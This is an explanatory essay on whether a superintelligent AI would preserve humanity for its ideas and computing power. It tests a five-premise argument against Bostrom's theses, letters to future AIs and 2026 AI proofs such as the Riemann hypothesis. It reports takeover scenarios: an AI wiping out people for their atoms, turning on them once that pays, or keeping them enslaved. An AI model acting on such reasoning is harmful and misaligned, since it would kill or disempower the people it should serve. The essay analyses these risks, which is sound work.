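# Would a sentient AI value human minds for their ideas and their computing power?

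## The argument, its premises and where it came from

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody knows how such a system would treat the people who built it. People have long worried that it would push humans aside or kill them, without malice, because they take up land and energy it could use for something else. Some writers answer that the AI would need human minds, both for ideas it would not have by itself and for the computing power of billions of brains. They conclude that even an AI that pursued only its own goals would keep people alive, and might come to care about them.

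Most of the writers who make this case do so in forum posts, essays and open letters, and they rarely spell out every step. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. The AI has goals that new ideas or more computation would serve.
2. Human minds supply ideas or computation that the AI lacks.
3. The AI cannot get the same thing more cheaply from AI minds it designs, from simulations of people or from the records they have left.
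4. The supply is worth more to the AI than people cost it in land, energy and risk.
5. The best way to draw on the supply is to keep people alive and free.

If all five hold, the AI would preserve people and come to value them.

Defenders tend to focus on one or two of these premises and assume the rest. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asserts premise 2 outright, claiming that genuine cognitive novelty requires people and AI to work together. *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026) supports premise 2 by arguing that any intelligence works from a simplified model of the world, and that people who defy its predictions show it where the model is wrong. On premise 3, however, the essay concedes that an AI might no longer need real people if it could simulate them faithfully using negligible resources.

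Critics strongly dispute premise 3 too. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on extinction risk from AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would benefit from diverse perspectives. But it argues that the superintelligence could get these by designing a wide range of AI minds, which could differ from one another far more than people do and would use much less energy.

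Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but the part of the conclusion that people would most want to be true depends on it, because an AI could need human minds and still keep them in terrible conditions. A reader of *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a post arguing that even an AI with alien goals would preserve humanity, asked why a free and happy society should be the richest source of novelty a superhuman intellect could devise, and why the AI wouldn't instead enslave people or breed a more compliant species. The answer in the same thread was that interference contaminates the data. A commenter on *living with agi how to avoid extinction* made a similar point, that an AI that controlled people totally might destroy the intuitive leaps it was keeping them for. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares count it as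 one happy coincidence too many that an AI with some odd reason to keep people would also keep them healthy, happy and free. The risk of contaminating the data does give an AI some reason to avoid heavy-handed control, but it wouldn't stop an AI from leaving a few thousand people alone and getting rid of everyone else.

The word "value" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. A thing has instrumental value as a means to a further goal, and final value if someone values it for its own sake. Money has instrumental value to nearly everyone; a friend usually has both kinds. The five premises concern only instrumental value, so they don't show that the AI would value people for their own sake. Together they give the AI a reason to keep people for as long as people remain the best means to its ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against relying on such reasons. In *The Superintelligent Will*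 (2012), he imagined an AI that cooperates with people because cooperation serves its goal, and pointed out that it would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to do better by destroying them.

The premises also don't require a sentient AI, meaning one that has experiences such as pleasure, boredom or loneliness. A system that felt nothing could still benefit from a good idea. Sentience matters to that missing last step, because an AI capable of loneliness might want company as well as advice. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that the large language models behind today's chatbots could have such feelings. On his account, feeling belongs to living bodies, which must work to stay alive and can fail.

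The definition of superintelligence gives some reason to doubt premise 2. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes a version from Bostrom's earlier work, under which the AI far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity. For premise 2 to hold, people would have to offer different ideas, since they could not generally offer better ones.

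### Gratitude, threats and simulated worlds

Writers who plead for humanity's survival usually mix this argument with others that have nothing to do with human thinking. The mixture is plainest in a long letter to future AIs by the researcher Alexey Turchin. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, wrote it out as a sum, which in shortened notation runs

V = S + H + B − R − A.

V is the value to the AI of preserving humanity. S is what it gains by satisfying the owners of the simulation it may be living in. H is the value of any other use it has for people, and B is the benefit of honouring an implied bargain with its makers. R is what it would gain by permanently ending the risk that people pose to it, and A is the value of their atoms and habitat. Humanity survives as long as V stays above zero. Premises 1 to 3 are about H alone, and premise 4 weighs H against R and A. S and B belong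 to other arguments.

Turchin's example for S is a promise that Rolf Nelson made in 2007. If people ever built a friendly AI, Nelson would have it simulate hostile AIs and switch off any that destroyed humanity, so that a real hostile AI could never be sure it wasn't in one of the simulations. This combines a threat with a simulation argument, and it would protect humans even if they had no ideas to offer. The bargain behind B is closer to gratitude, in which the AI is benevolent to people in return for their creating it without delay. Some authors combine gratitude and usefulness. Grinnell College's *Humans, AI, and the Long Horizon* predicts that advanced AIs would want to maintain the cognitive richness of the species that gave rise to them, and also calls people a resource.

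*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) is the hardest case to distinguish from this argument. It sets out "Simulation Theology", a worldview meant for AIs to hold, in which the world is a simulation and human lives matter because of the data they provide. People have to live freely and variously, because uniform or managed lives yield data of little value, and an AI that spoiled the data would risk correction or termination. Human variety and freedom matter here just as they do in premises 2 and 5, but they serve the simulation's purpose, and the AI need never learn anything from anyone.

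One way to sort these appeals is by whether they still apply to an AI that is certain that nobody is watching it, that nobody can punish it and that it owes nobody anything. The argument from human ideas should still apply, but the others do not.

### From Butler's letter to the posts of 2026

The oldest version of the argument concerns labour. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the pen name "Cellarius". It predicted that machines would come to rule the earth and would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, reproduce them. But he thought this dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that machines were already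 helping to make other machines. This condition is the same as premise 3, except that it concerns factories instead of minds. Butler does not seem to have been very reassured by the prospect of kind treatment, since the letter ends by urging war to the death against every machine.

A century and a half later, the argument still had few defenders in print. In 2012 Kaj Sotala, while drafting the survey he later published with Roman Yampolskiy, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for examples of a position he called "They Will Need Us". He wanted arguments that an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying humanity, and he excluded the separate claim that it would do better to trade with people. He already had two examples, Butler's and one from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had argued from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof that human minds can do something no machine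 can. A reader pointed out that even if Lucas were right, an AI would hardly regret losing that skill.

The request produced little, but one reader passed on two remarks from an interview with Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Vinge had said that life is such a tangled program that it is very hard to remove every dependency on it. He had also said that if all the machines vanished, people would build their way up to a singularity again, which makes humanity a kind of backup system. The second remark gives an AI a reason to keep people even if they have no ideas it lacks, so it supports the conclusion without premise 2.

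Sotala and Yampolskiy's published survey has no heading for "They Will Need Us" among the reasons for doing nothing. The closest argument there is an earlier view of Heylighen's that a stand-alone computer is very unlikely to become superintelligent, because the distributed intelligence of a society always outmatches any individual mind. He expected superintelligence to come instead from linking everyone on Earth into a "global brain". Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that AIs could themselves form such a society. If AIs copied themselves and communicated perfectly, they might come to make up most of the global brain, and could then act against the wishes of the humans in it.

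Meanwhile, the argument had also appeared in letters addressed to AI itself. Turchin identifies several forerunners. J. Storrs Hall opened his 2007 book *Beyond AI* with an open letter urging future AIs to keep their consciences. The artist George Widener makes intricate pictures out of digits for future AIs to decipher, in the hope that they will preserve people as a source of entertainment. Turchin wrote his own letter in 2017 and revised it up to 2021. It presents around forty arguments, most of them about small chances of large losses, to what he calls "Young AI", a system that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent.

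The letter's section on practical uses contains an early form of most of the present argument. Turchin writes that each person holds a lot of unique information that would be almost impossible to reconstruct once lost. An early AI might also use human brains as an effective supercomputer, and a mature one might discover a use for people that nobody can foresee now, which is an appeal to option value. But he heavily qualifies the first two points. The AI could keep the information by scanning brains, which would not keep anyone alive in the ordinary sense. And once it had outgrown its biological supercomputer, it might spare people only because killing them would take more effort than their atoms were worth. He estimated a chance of around 1% that this message, or a better one, would make an unsafe AI safer.

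In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller posted a similar open letter, asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. It covers simulations, hidden traps, aliens and property rights, but barely mentions human thinking, apart from an offer to keep producing training data. Chakrabarti (2025) rewrote that letter and gave ideas a larger role. He suggests that a few people out of billions may produce insights or works far outside anything the AI has seen, while the others sustain the civilisation in which those few can appear. The AI might therefore benefit from maintaining diverse cognitive approaches, in case the human one complements its own. This is one of the few attempts to explain why an AI should want to keep billions of people and not only the exceptional few.

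It is doubtful that any such letter could achieve much. In *Writing For The AIs*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that if an AI forms its opinions by averaging over everything it has read, one essay will barely affect them. If it thinks a question through for itself, a superintelligence will think well past the point where the essay could help. Turchin accepts the second point, and he writes for Young AI because he says a superintelligence could reach all his conclusions without reading them. Although one example settles nothing, this admission is awkward for a defender of premise 2, because Turchin composed these ideas over years for an AI's benefit and yet thinks the AI would not need a human to supply them.

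### Would the AI have any use for new ideas?

Several posts argue from what an AI would want instead of pleading. *AI Needs Us?* supposes that a superintelligence has already met most of its practical needs, so its core incentive may simply be to learn, and people are among the most complex things it could learn about. *instrumental convergence and human extinction* starts with an AI whose final goal is learning and growing, and infers that it would highly value people as sources of information and creativity. Both posts assume premise 1 as part of the AI's character. Bostrom set out a thesis in 2012 that counts against this assumption.

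Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. A brilliant AI could care only about calculating the decimals of pi, or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But if the thesis is roughly right, we can't assume that a superintelligence will be curious or kind. Curiosity as a goal would have to come from how its makers designed or trained it.

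A curious AI might not be curious about people. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* observed that the only way to know more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would also build ever larger computers, perhaps out of the atoms that people are made of. The post's argument gives an AI equal reason to preserve every source of information, so it cannot show that the AI would put people first.

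Bostrom's other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, gives premise 1 a better foundation. It holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. From the aim of improving one's own thinking, he infers that agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes both knowledge of one's environment and control over it in its own list of such aims, and counts humans as part of that environment. So an AI that wanted only paperclips would still have a reason to learn.

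Heylighen rejects both theses, at least for language models. He argues that they absorb human values as well as knowledge from the text they learn from, and that they rely on those values to judge what is relevant. Without such a guide, he says, an intelligence would face more possibilities than any physical computer could evaluate. He also argues that a language model's goals come from a user's prompt and not from any drive of its own. If he is right about the values, the five-premise case for usefulness may be unnecessary, because an AI that had absorbed concern for people would already have a reason to spare them. His point about goals is a weaker objection, because a system working towards a user's goal has the same reasons to gather information and resources while it works as one pursuing its own. It also need not evaluate every possibility to see that more resources would help, since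 people can see this with very limited brains.

Suppose then that premise 1 rests on convergence. How far does that carry it? In decision theory, as Bostrom notes, the value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of the best decision made with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision made without it. In symbols,

value of I = E[max over a of E(U | a, I)] − max over a of E(U | a),

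where I is the information, a ranges over the available actions, U is how well things turn out by the agent's own lights, and E is the average weighted by probability.

For example, suppose an AI must choose between two factory designs. Design A yields 100 units for certain, and design B yields 120 or 90 with equal odds. Without more information, the AI picks B, which averages 105. If a human engineer can tell it in advance what B will yield, the AI can build B when the answer is 120 and A when the answer is 90. It then gets 120 or 100 with equal odds, an average of 110, so the engineer's knowledge is worth 5 units. But if B's lower yield were 101 instead of 90, the AI would build B whatever the engineer said, and the engineer's report would be worth nothing, even if it were just as new to the AI and just as true.

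The weak point in premise 1 is that knowledge helps with almost any goal only while some decision is still open. If nothing an AI could plausibly hear would change what it does, it has no instrumental use for further ideas from people or anyone else. Bostrom illustrates this with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself in place and then digests part of its own brain.

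*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* tries to keep the question open permanently. A paperclip maximiser spreading through space might one day meet a rival, such as a screwdriver maximiser. It cannot know in advance which patterns will matter in that contest, so it should keep studying the richest source of patterns it has found, which is human civilisation. A possible rival is a fair reason for an AI to keep learning, but a weak reason to keep learning *from people*. On the standard measure, information never has negative value before any costs are counted, and nearly anything in the universe has a small chance of proving useful, so the AI still has to decide where to look first.

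The premise seems most likely to hold for a young AI that still has much to work out, or for one whose goals have no natural limit. Bostrom expects an agent to value better thinking very highly if it has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

An AI that has settled on a strategy can still want more computing power. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again. Each check would add less than the one before, but an AI with nothing better to do would never have a reason to stop. Such an AI could use any amount of computing power long after it had run out of uses for new ideas, so premise 1 is stronger for computation than for ideas. For the same reason, the AI would also want the land, energy and matter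 that people live on.

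## What a new idea is, and whether AI needs people to have one

Premise 2 requires human minds to supply something an AI lacks, and whether they supply new ideas depends on what counts as new. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, and historically new if nobody has had it before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that there are infinitely many primes has a psychologically new idea, even though Euclid wrote down a proof more than two thousand years ago. The first person to prove it had an idea that was new in both senses.

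AI systems have had plenty of ideas like the schoolgirl's. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to them, and 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). In such cases, it is hard to tell whether a model rediscovered the answer or partly reproduced it from its training text. The First Proof project avoids this problem by collecting research problems from mathematicians who have solved them but never posted the solutions online. Tao reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that, on seven of the ten problems in the second batch, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing.

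Premise 2 needs a slightly different sense of "new" from either of Boden's. An AI would gain from an idea that is new to it and that it would not soon have come up with by itself. This could include an old technique that every plumber knows but nobody has written down, and would exclude a theorem nobody has thought of if the AI could soon prove it for a hundred dollars.

Boden also described three ways to produce something new. *Combination* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. *Exploration* uses an accepted set of rules to make something nobody has made before, as when Bach wrote another fugue. *Transformation* changes one of the rules, which allows ideas that nobody could have had under the old rules. Geometers did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption that exactly one parallel to a given line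 runs through any point outside it.

Machines can combine ideas. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million ideas, and a simple program can list them all. Nearly all of them would be worthless, so the skill lies in recognising the few that aren't. A famous example of exploration by a machine is from 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be excellent. The rules of Go, unchanged for centuries, had always allowed the move.

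Transformation therefore seems most likely to support premise 2. But in 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins, who formalized Boden's scheme, argued that changing the rules is itself exploration of a space of possible rule sets. If he is right, a machine needs no special faculty to change the rules. It does need some way to tell a good new rule from a bad one, which can be hard when the old standards change too.

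### Can a machine originate anything?

Ada Lovelace gave the oldest argument that a machine cannot have new ideas. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, she wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered two versions of this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The first is that a machine never does anything really new. He asked who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from what others taught them. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. He said that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not bothered to calculate what they would do. He thought the objection mistakenly assumed that anyone who knows a fact instantly knows everything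 that follows from it, an error he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. Surprise alone proves little, since dice are surprising too, but his point about consequences is strong. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet knowing them was not enough to foresee AlphaGo's move 37.

Lovelace's wording also fits today's systems badly. Engineers who train a language model choose a procedure and a body of text, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model. Nobody orders the model to have any particular idea. A defender of Lovelace can answer that the ideas must then come from the people who wrote the text, so the machine depends on them instead of its programmers.

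The argument from Gödel, which J. R. Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed in two books, is more ambitious. A formal system F is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine could grind out theorems one by one. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to write, for any such system strong enough for basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, and would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. Lucas then reasons like this:

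1. Suppose that my mathematical ability is no more than that of some formal system F.
2. F cannot prove its sentence G.
3. I can see that G is true.
4. So I can do something F cannot, and I am not F. The same goes for every other F, so I am not a machine.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960 to an earlier form of the argument, attacks step 3. What Gödel's reasoning lets anyone see is a conditional,

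Con(F) → G,

where Con(F) states that F is consistent. F can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, a person must also know that F is consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. The system can't settle the matter either: Tao sums up Gödel's result as showing that no formal system can be consistent, sufficiently expressive and able to prove its own consistency, all at once. People appear to be no better placed, and they contradict themselves fairly often. Nor does an AI have to behave like a single fixed F that prints only theorems. It can guess, make mistakes and adopt Con(F) as a new axiom because it looks plausible, much as people do.

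Even if Lucas was right, an AI would lose little by being unable to vouch for sentences like G, as Sotala's reader pointed out. An AI that did want this ability might not need people for it. Penrose explains the ability by proposing that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate. His argument limits only what computation can do, so an AI could build devices that use the same physics or grow nerve cells in a dish. If it still wanted human mathematicians, a few dozen would probably be enough. Lovelace's objection gives an AI even less reason to keep people alive. If a machine's originality belongs to its programmers, they contributed it when they wrote the program, and the machine gains nothing more from their staying alive.

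### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematics of 2026 allows a more direct test, because we can see how much people contributed when AI systems solved problems that no one had been able to solve. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' move 37.

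The hypothesis concerns how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis holds, the estimate cannot be off by more than about 1.1 million. Formally, the hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. It states that every input at which the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

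Alpöge says he set the direction and Claude did most of the work at the end. He had been combining two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" setting. He then steered the search towards a setting where they might work again, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he says in a remark quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026).

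Alpöge gives one example of what Claude added. The proof derives from a method Sergei Stepanov devised for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method needs a function that vanishes many times over at the same points, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to that. The toy setting suggested imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each supplying a little of the missing repetition. Claude proposed making the chain √X links long for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge calls this a line that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He also admits he has little mastery of some of the advanced theory in the proof, and he paraphrases Claude's summary to describe the parts where Claude was the expert.

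He released the proof as code in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. The proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein's own checks, which included a second, independently written checking program, finished the next day without an error. So the theorem is true, but no human has read the whole proof. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

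People and AI systems immediately began working on an explanation. Rubinstein posted a guide, written with three AI systems, that had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it derives in turn from thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading.

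In Boden's terms, Alpöge describes a combination of two ideas, followed by a long exploration of theory that number theorists mostly already had. Until someone can explain the proof, it is hard to judge whether Claude also changed any rules. Alpöge seems to think the conceptual change is still to come. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks the real lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that the proof is raw material for finding them.

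### Results that experts can explain

A weaker result, but one that is easier to classify, came on 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a human would have got for this "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

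The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros in question stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1, but not that their real part is exactly ½. Number theorists analyzed the proof within two weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they had long expected any proof to need new concepts, and that this one needed none. Alexander Dunn, who with Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it used, came close to defining combination when he called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

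Claude had produced another combination in August, with even less human help. According to Anthropic, the model combined several mathematicians' earlier results to raise a bound concerning the zeros of the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. The human contributed little more than encouragement, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, and the run went through some 650 failed ideas. Anthropic's published record of the session describes one person talking over 54 hours with a coordinating copy of the model, which did almost no mathematics itself. Much like a good research supervisor, it wrote briefs for about 60 other copies, typically giving each one a target, earlier reports to read and its own forecast of the outcome. It also required them to test their arguments on a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail,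 because an argument that worked there too would have to be wrong.

Two counterexamples show exploration most clearly. The first concerns polynomial mappings, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture was that such a mapping never sends two points to the same place if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that it is easy to write down mappings that merge points, or mappings with a constant determinant. Finding a mapping with both properties was hard, and an AI found one in July 2026.

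The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator of a certain kind maps some smaller part of its space into itself. In finite-dimensional spaces the answer is yes, because every complex linear transformation has at least one direction that it only stretches or rotates. For infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of quantum mechanics, nobody knew. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal Claude model settled the question on 14 November by building an operator with no such part. The operator is the limit of a sequence that starts from transformations of larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Each of these transformations reduces everything to zero if applied enough times. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording. The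 paper is five pages long. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) notes that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

Nine days before it finished, Claude had read a construction from an October OpenAI result on a related, easier question. That construction keeps the blocks of its operator apart, whereas Claude coupled copies of one block with small disturbances. So the new outside idea came from another company's AI. Both systems had learned from decades of human work, including counterexamples that Per Enflo and Charles Read built in the 1980s for a more general class of spaces, but the latest step did not need a person to have a new idea.

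The September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, points the other way. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced it had found the solution, then corrected itself to acknowledge Spanish researchers' contribution. The headline quoted the researchers as saying that the method was theirs. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) names Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez Zoroa as the story's two main figures. This is the year's best evidence for premise 2, since the ideas were recent and came from people.

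None of the 2026 results is a clear case of transformation. In every one, the AI worked on a question that people had posed, using definitions that people had chosen. A defender of premise 2 can fairly say that changing the rules remains a human speciality for now. The quasi-Riemann proof weakens this defence, because experts had wrongly thought that problem would need new concepts. AI systems can also contradict what they have read. Quanta Magazine describes an AI finding a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible, though this was also exploration because the definitions didn't change.

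### Would an AI miss human understanding?

Some philosophers and mathematicians think this measure leaves out what matters. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible to human beings, shareable among them and a source of insight for them. On their view, code that only a machine can check is not a proof in the full sense, even if the theorem is certain. One reason they give is that people who can't read a proof have to trust the machine, while those who can follow it need not take anybody's word for the result.

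Tao reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He would count a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after a computer has verified it. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, communicating it clearly, getting the community to digest and accept it, and working it into the definitive theory of the field. In the last stage, which he calls canonicalization, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find its "right proof rather than its first proof" and connect it to neighbouring results. He considers this stage the most valuable and the hardest for AI tools to speed up.

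An AI that was indifferent to human understanding would lose nothing by failing to meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard, because that standard includes human insight by definition. The worry about trust would also be different for such an AI, because it could run the checks itself. It would still have to make sure that the formal statement was the one intended. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. But an AI working for its own purposes would know what it had meant to ask at least as well as a person would.

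Tao's last stage is harder for the AI to dismiss. A theory in its right form is shorter and more general, and it makes the next problem easier. Any mind with limited time and memory benefits from such a theory, whether or not it cares who else understands. Tao adds that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people "painstakingly built and rebuilt over the centuries", because the systems learned from those theories. If people stopped doing this work and machines could not take it over, an AI would eventually have a huge number of correct results but poor tools for using them.

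The evidence on whether machines can take over the work of digesting mathematics is mixed. Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often covers trivial steps at length, rushes through the interesting ones and doesn't explain how a result relates to earlier work. But Sernau's readable edition is about 58 times shorter than the original proof. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis within ten days of the announcement, though that extension still depends on three published theorems. People directed both efforts and AI did a large part of the work, so neither is an example of a machine digesting mathematics alone.

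An AI might also want its theories in a form that suits itself. Fortune (2026) reports Buzzard's description of understanding something as making it "fit in your brain", so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. By that test, understanding depends on the size of the brain. A 76,000-line proof doesn't fit in a human one, but a larger mind might hold it all and see which parts matter. Such an AI would have good reason to digest mathematics, but not to make the result readable for humans. Mathematicians, by contrast, want to read the proofs. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a group of them at a 2024 workshop who didn't mind whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem, as long as they could read the proof.

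### Learning from machine output

Tao's remark about training data brings back the stronger version of Lovelace's objection, that the machine depends on the people who wrote the text it learned from. Defenders of premise 2 sometimes add that an AI trained only on its own output would get worse. The best-known support for this is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

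Sampling causes much of the collapse. Suppose a model learns how often each thing occurs in its data, then generates 1,000 examples from which the next model learns. Something that occurs once in a thousand has a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%, of not appearing at all. Once it is missing, no later model in the chain can learn it, so rare things disappear first. The common things then become more alike. If each model fits a bell curve to M examples from the one before, using the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the spread, the expected variance after n generations is

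(1 − 1/M)ⁿ × the original variance.

With 100 examples per generation, 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Real models add further errors because they never fit their data perfectly.

Shumailov and colleagues tried this with a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text to replace them, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept a random tenth of the original articles in the training data at every step, the models deteriorated only slightly.

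Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues followed this up in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacing the old data at each generation with keeping all of it and adding the new output. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could work out the error exactly. If c is the error of a model that learns from the original data alone, then after n generations

- with replacement, the error is c × n, which grows without limit;
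- with accumulation, it is at most c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = c × π²/6, or about 1.64c.

The reason is that the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so it moves the estimate by only 1/n of its own random error and adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/n². In experiments with language models and with generators of images and molecules, replacing the data also made the models worse, while accumulating it stopped the decline. An AI could prevent collapse this way by keeping a good archive, without keeping the people who wrote it.

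An archive only stops a model from getting worse. To improve without people, the model needs some source of correction, and in mathematics, programming and games a mechanical check can provide one. DeepMind showed this for Go in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules and from playing itself, without any human games. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

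*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, applied the idea to language models. One model invented programming puzzles and solved them, and a computer ran the code to check its answers. Each puzzle left out a program, its input or its output, and the model had to supply the missing part. The model earned one reward for solving a puzzle and another for posing it. If it solved a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for posing it was 1 − s, except that puzzles it always or never solved earned nothing. This pushed it towards hard puzzles that it could sometimes solve. On average, it scored slightly higher than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

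The check is essential because without it a model can end up learning its own mistakes. *R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, used a similar scheme for mathematics without an outside checker, and took the model's most frequent answer as correct. The models improved at first, but as the questions became harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

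Machine output can become good training material even if nobody reads it, as long as a reliable check confirms that it is correct. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which practised on about 80 million formal problems. Another model had made most of these by translating around a million human problems into Lean. For the hardest competition questions, AlphaProof also generated variants of the question and trained on those before trying again. Later systems could likewise learn from the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, which are correct mathematics that no person wrote by hand.

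Current language models clearly need *past* human text. The models in *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* were trained on an enormous amount of it before their self-training began, and people wrote the problems AlphaProof started from. AlphaGo Zero did without human text only because the rules of Go fully define winning. But Premise 2 gives a reason to keep people alive only if AI depends on *future* human thought, which is a separate claim with much less evidence.

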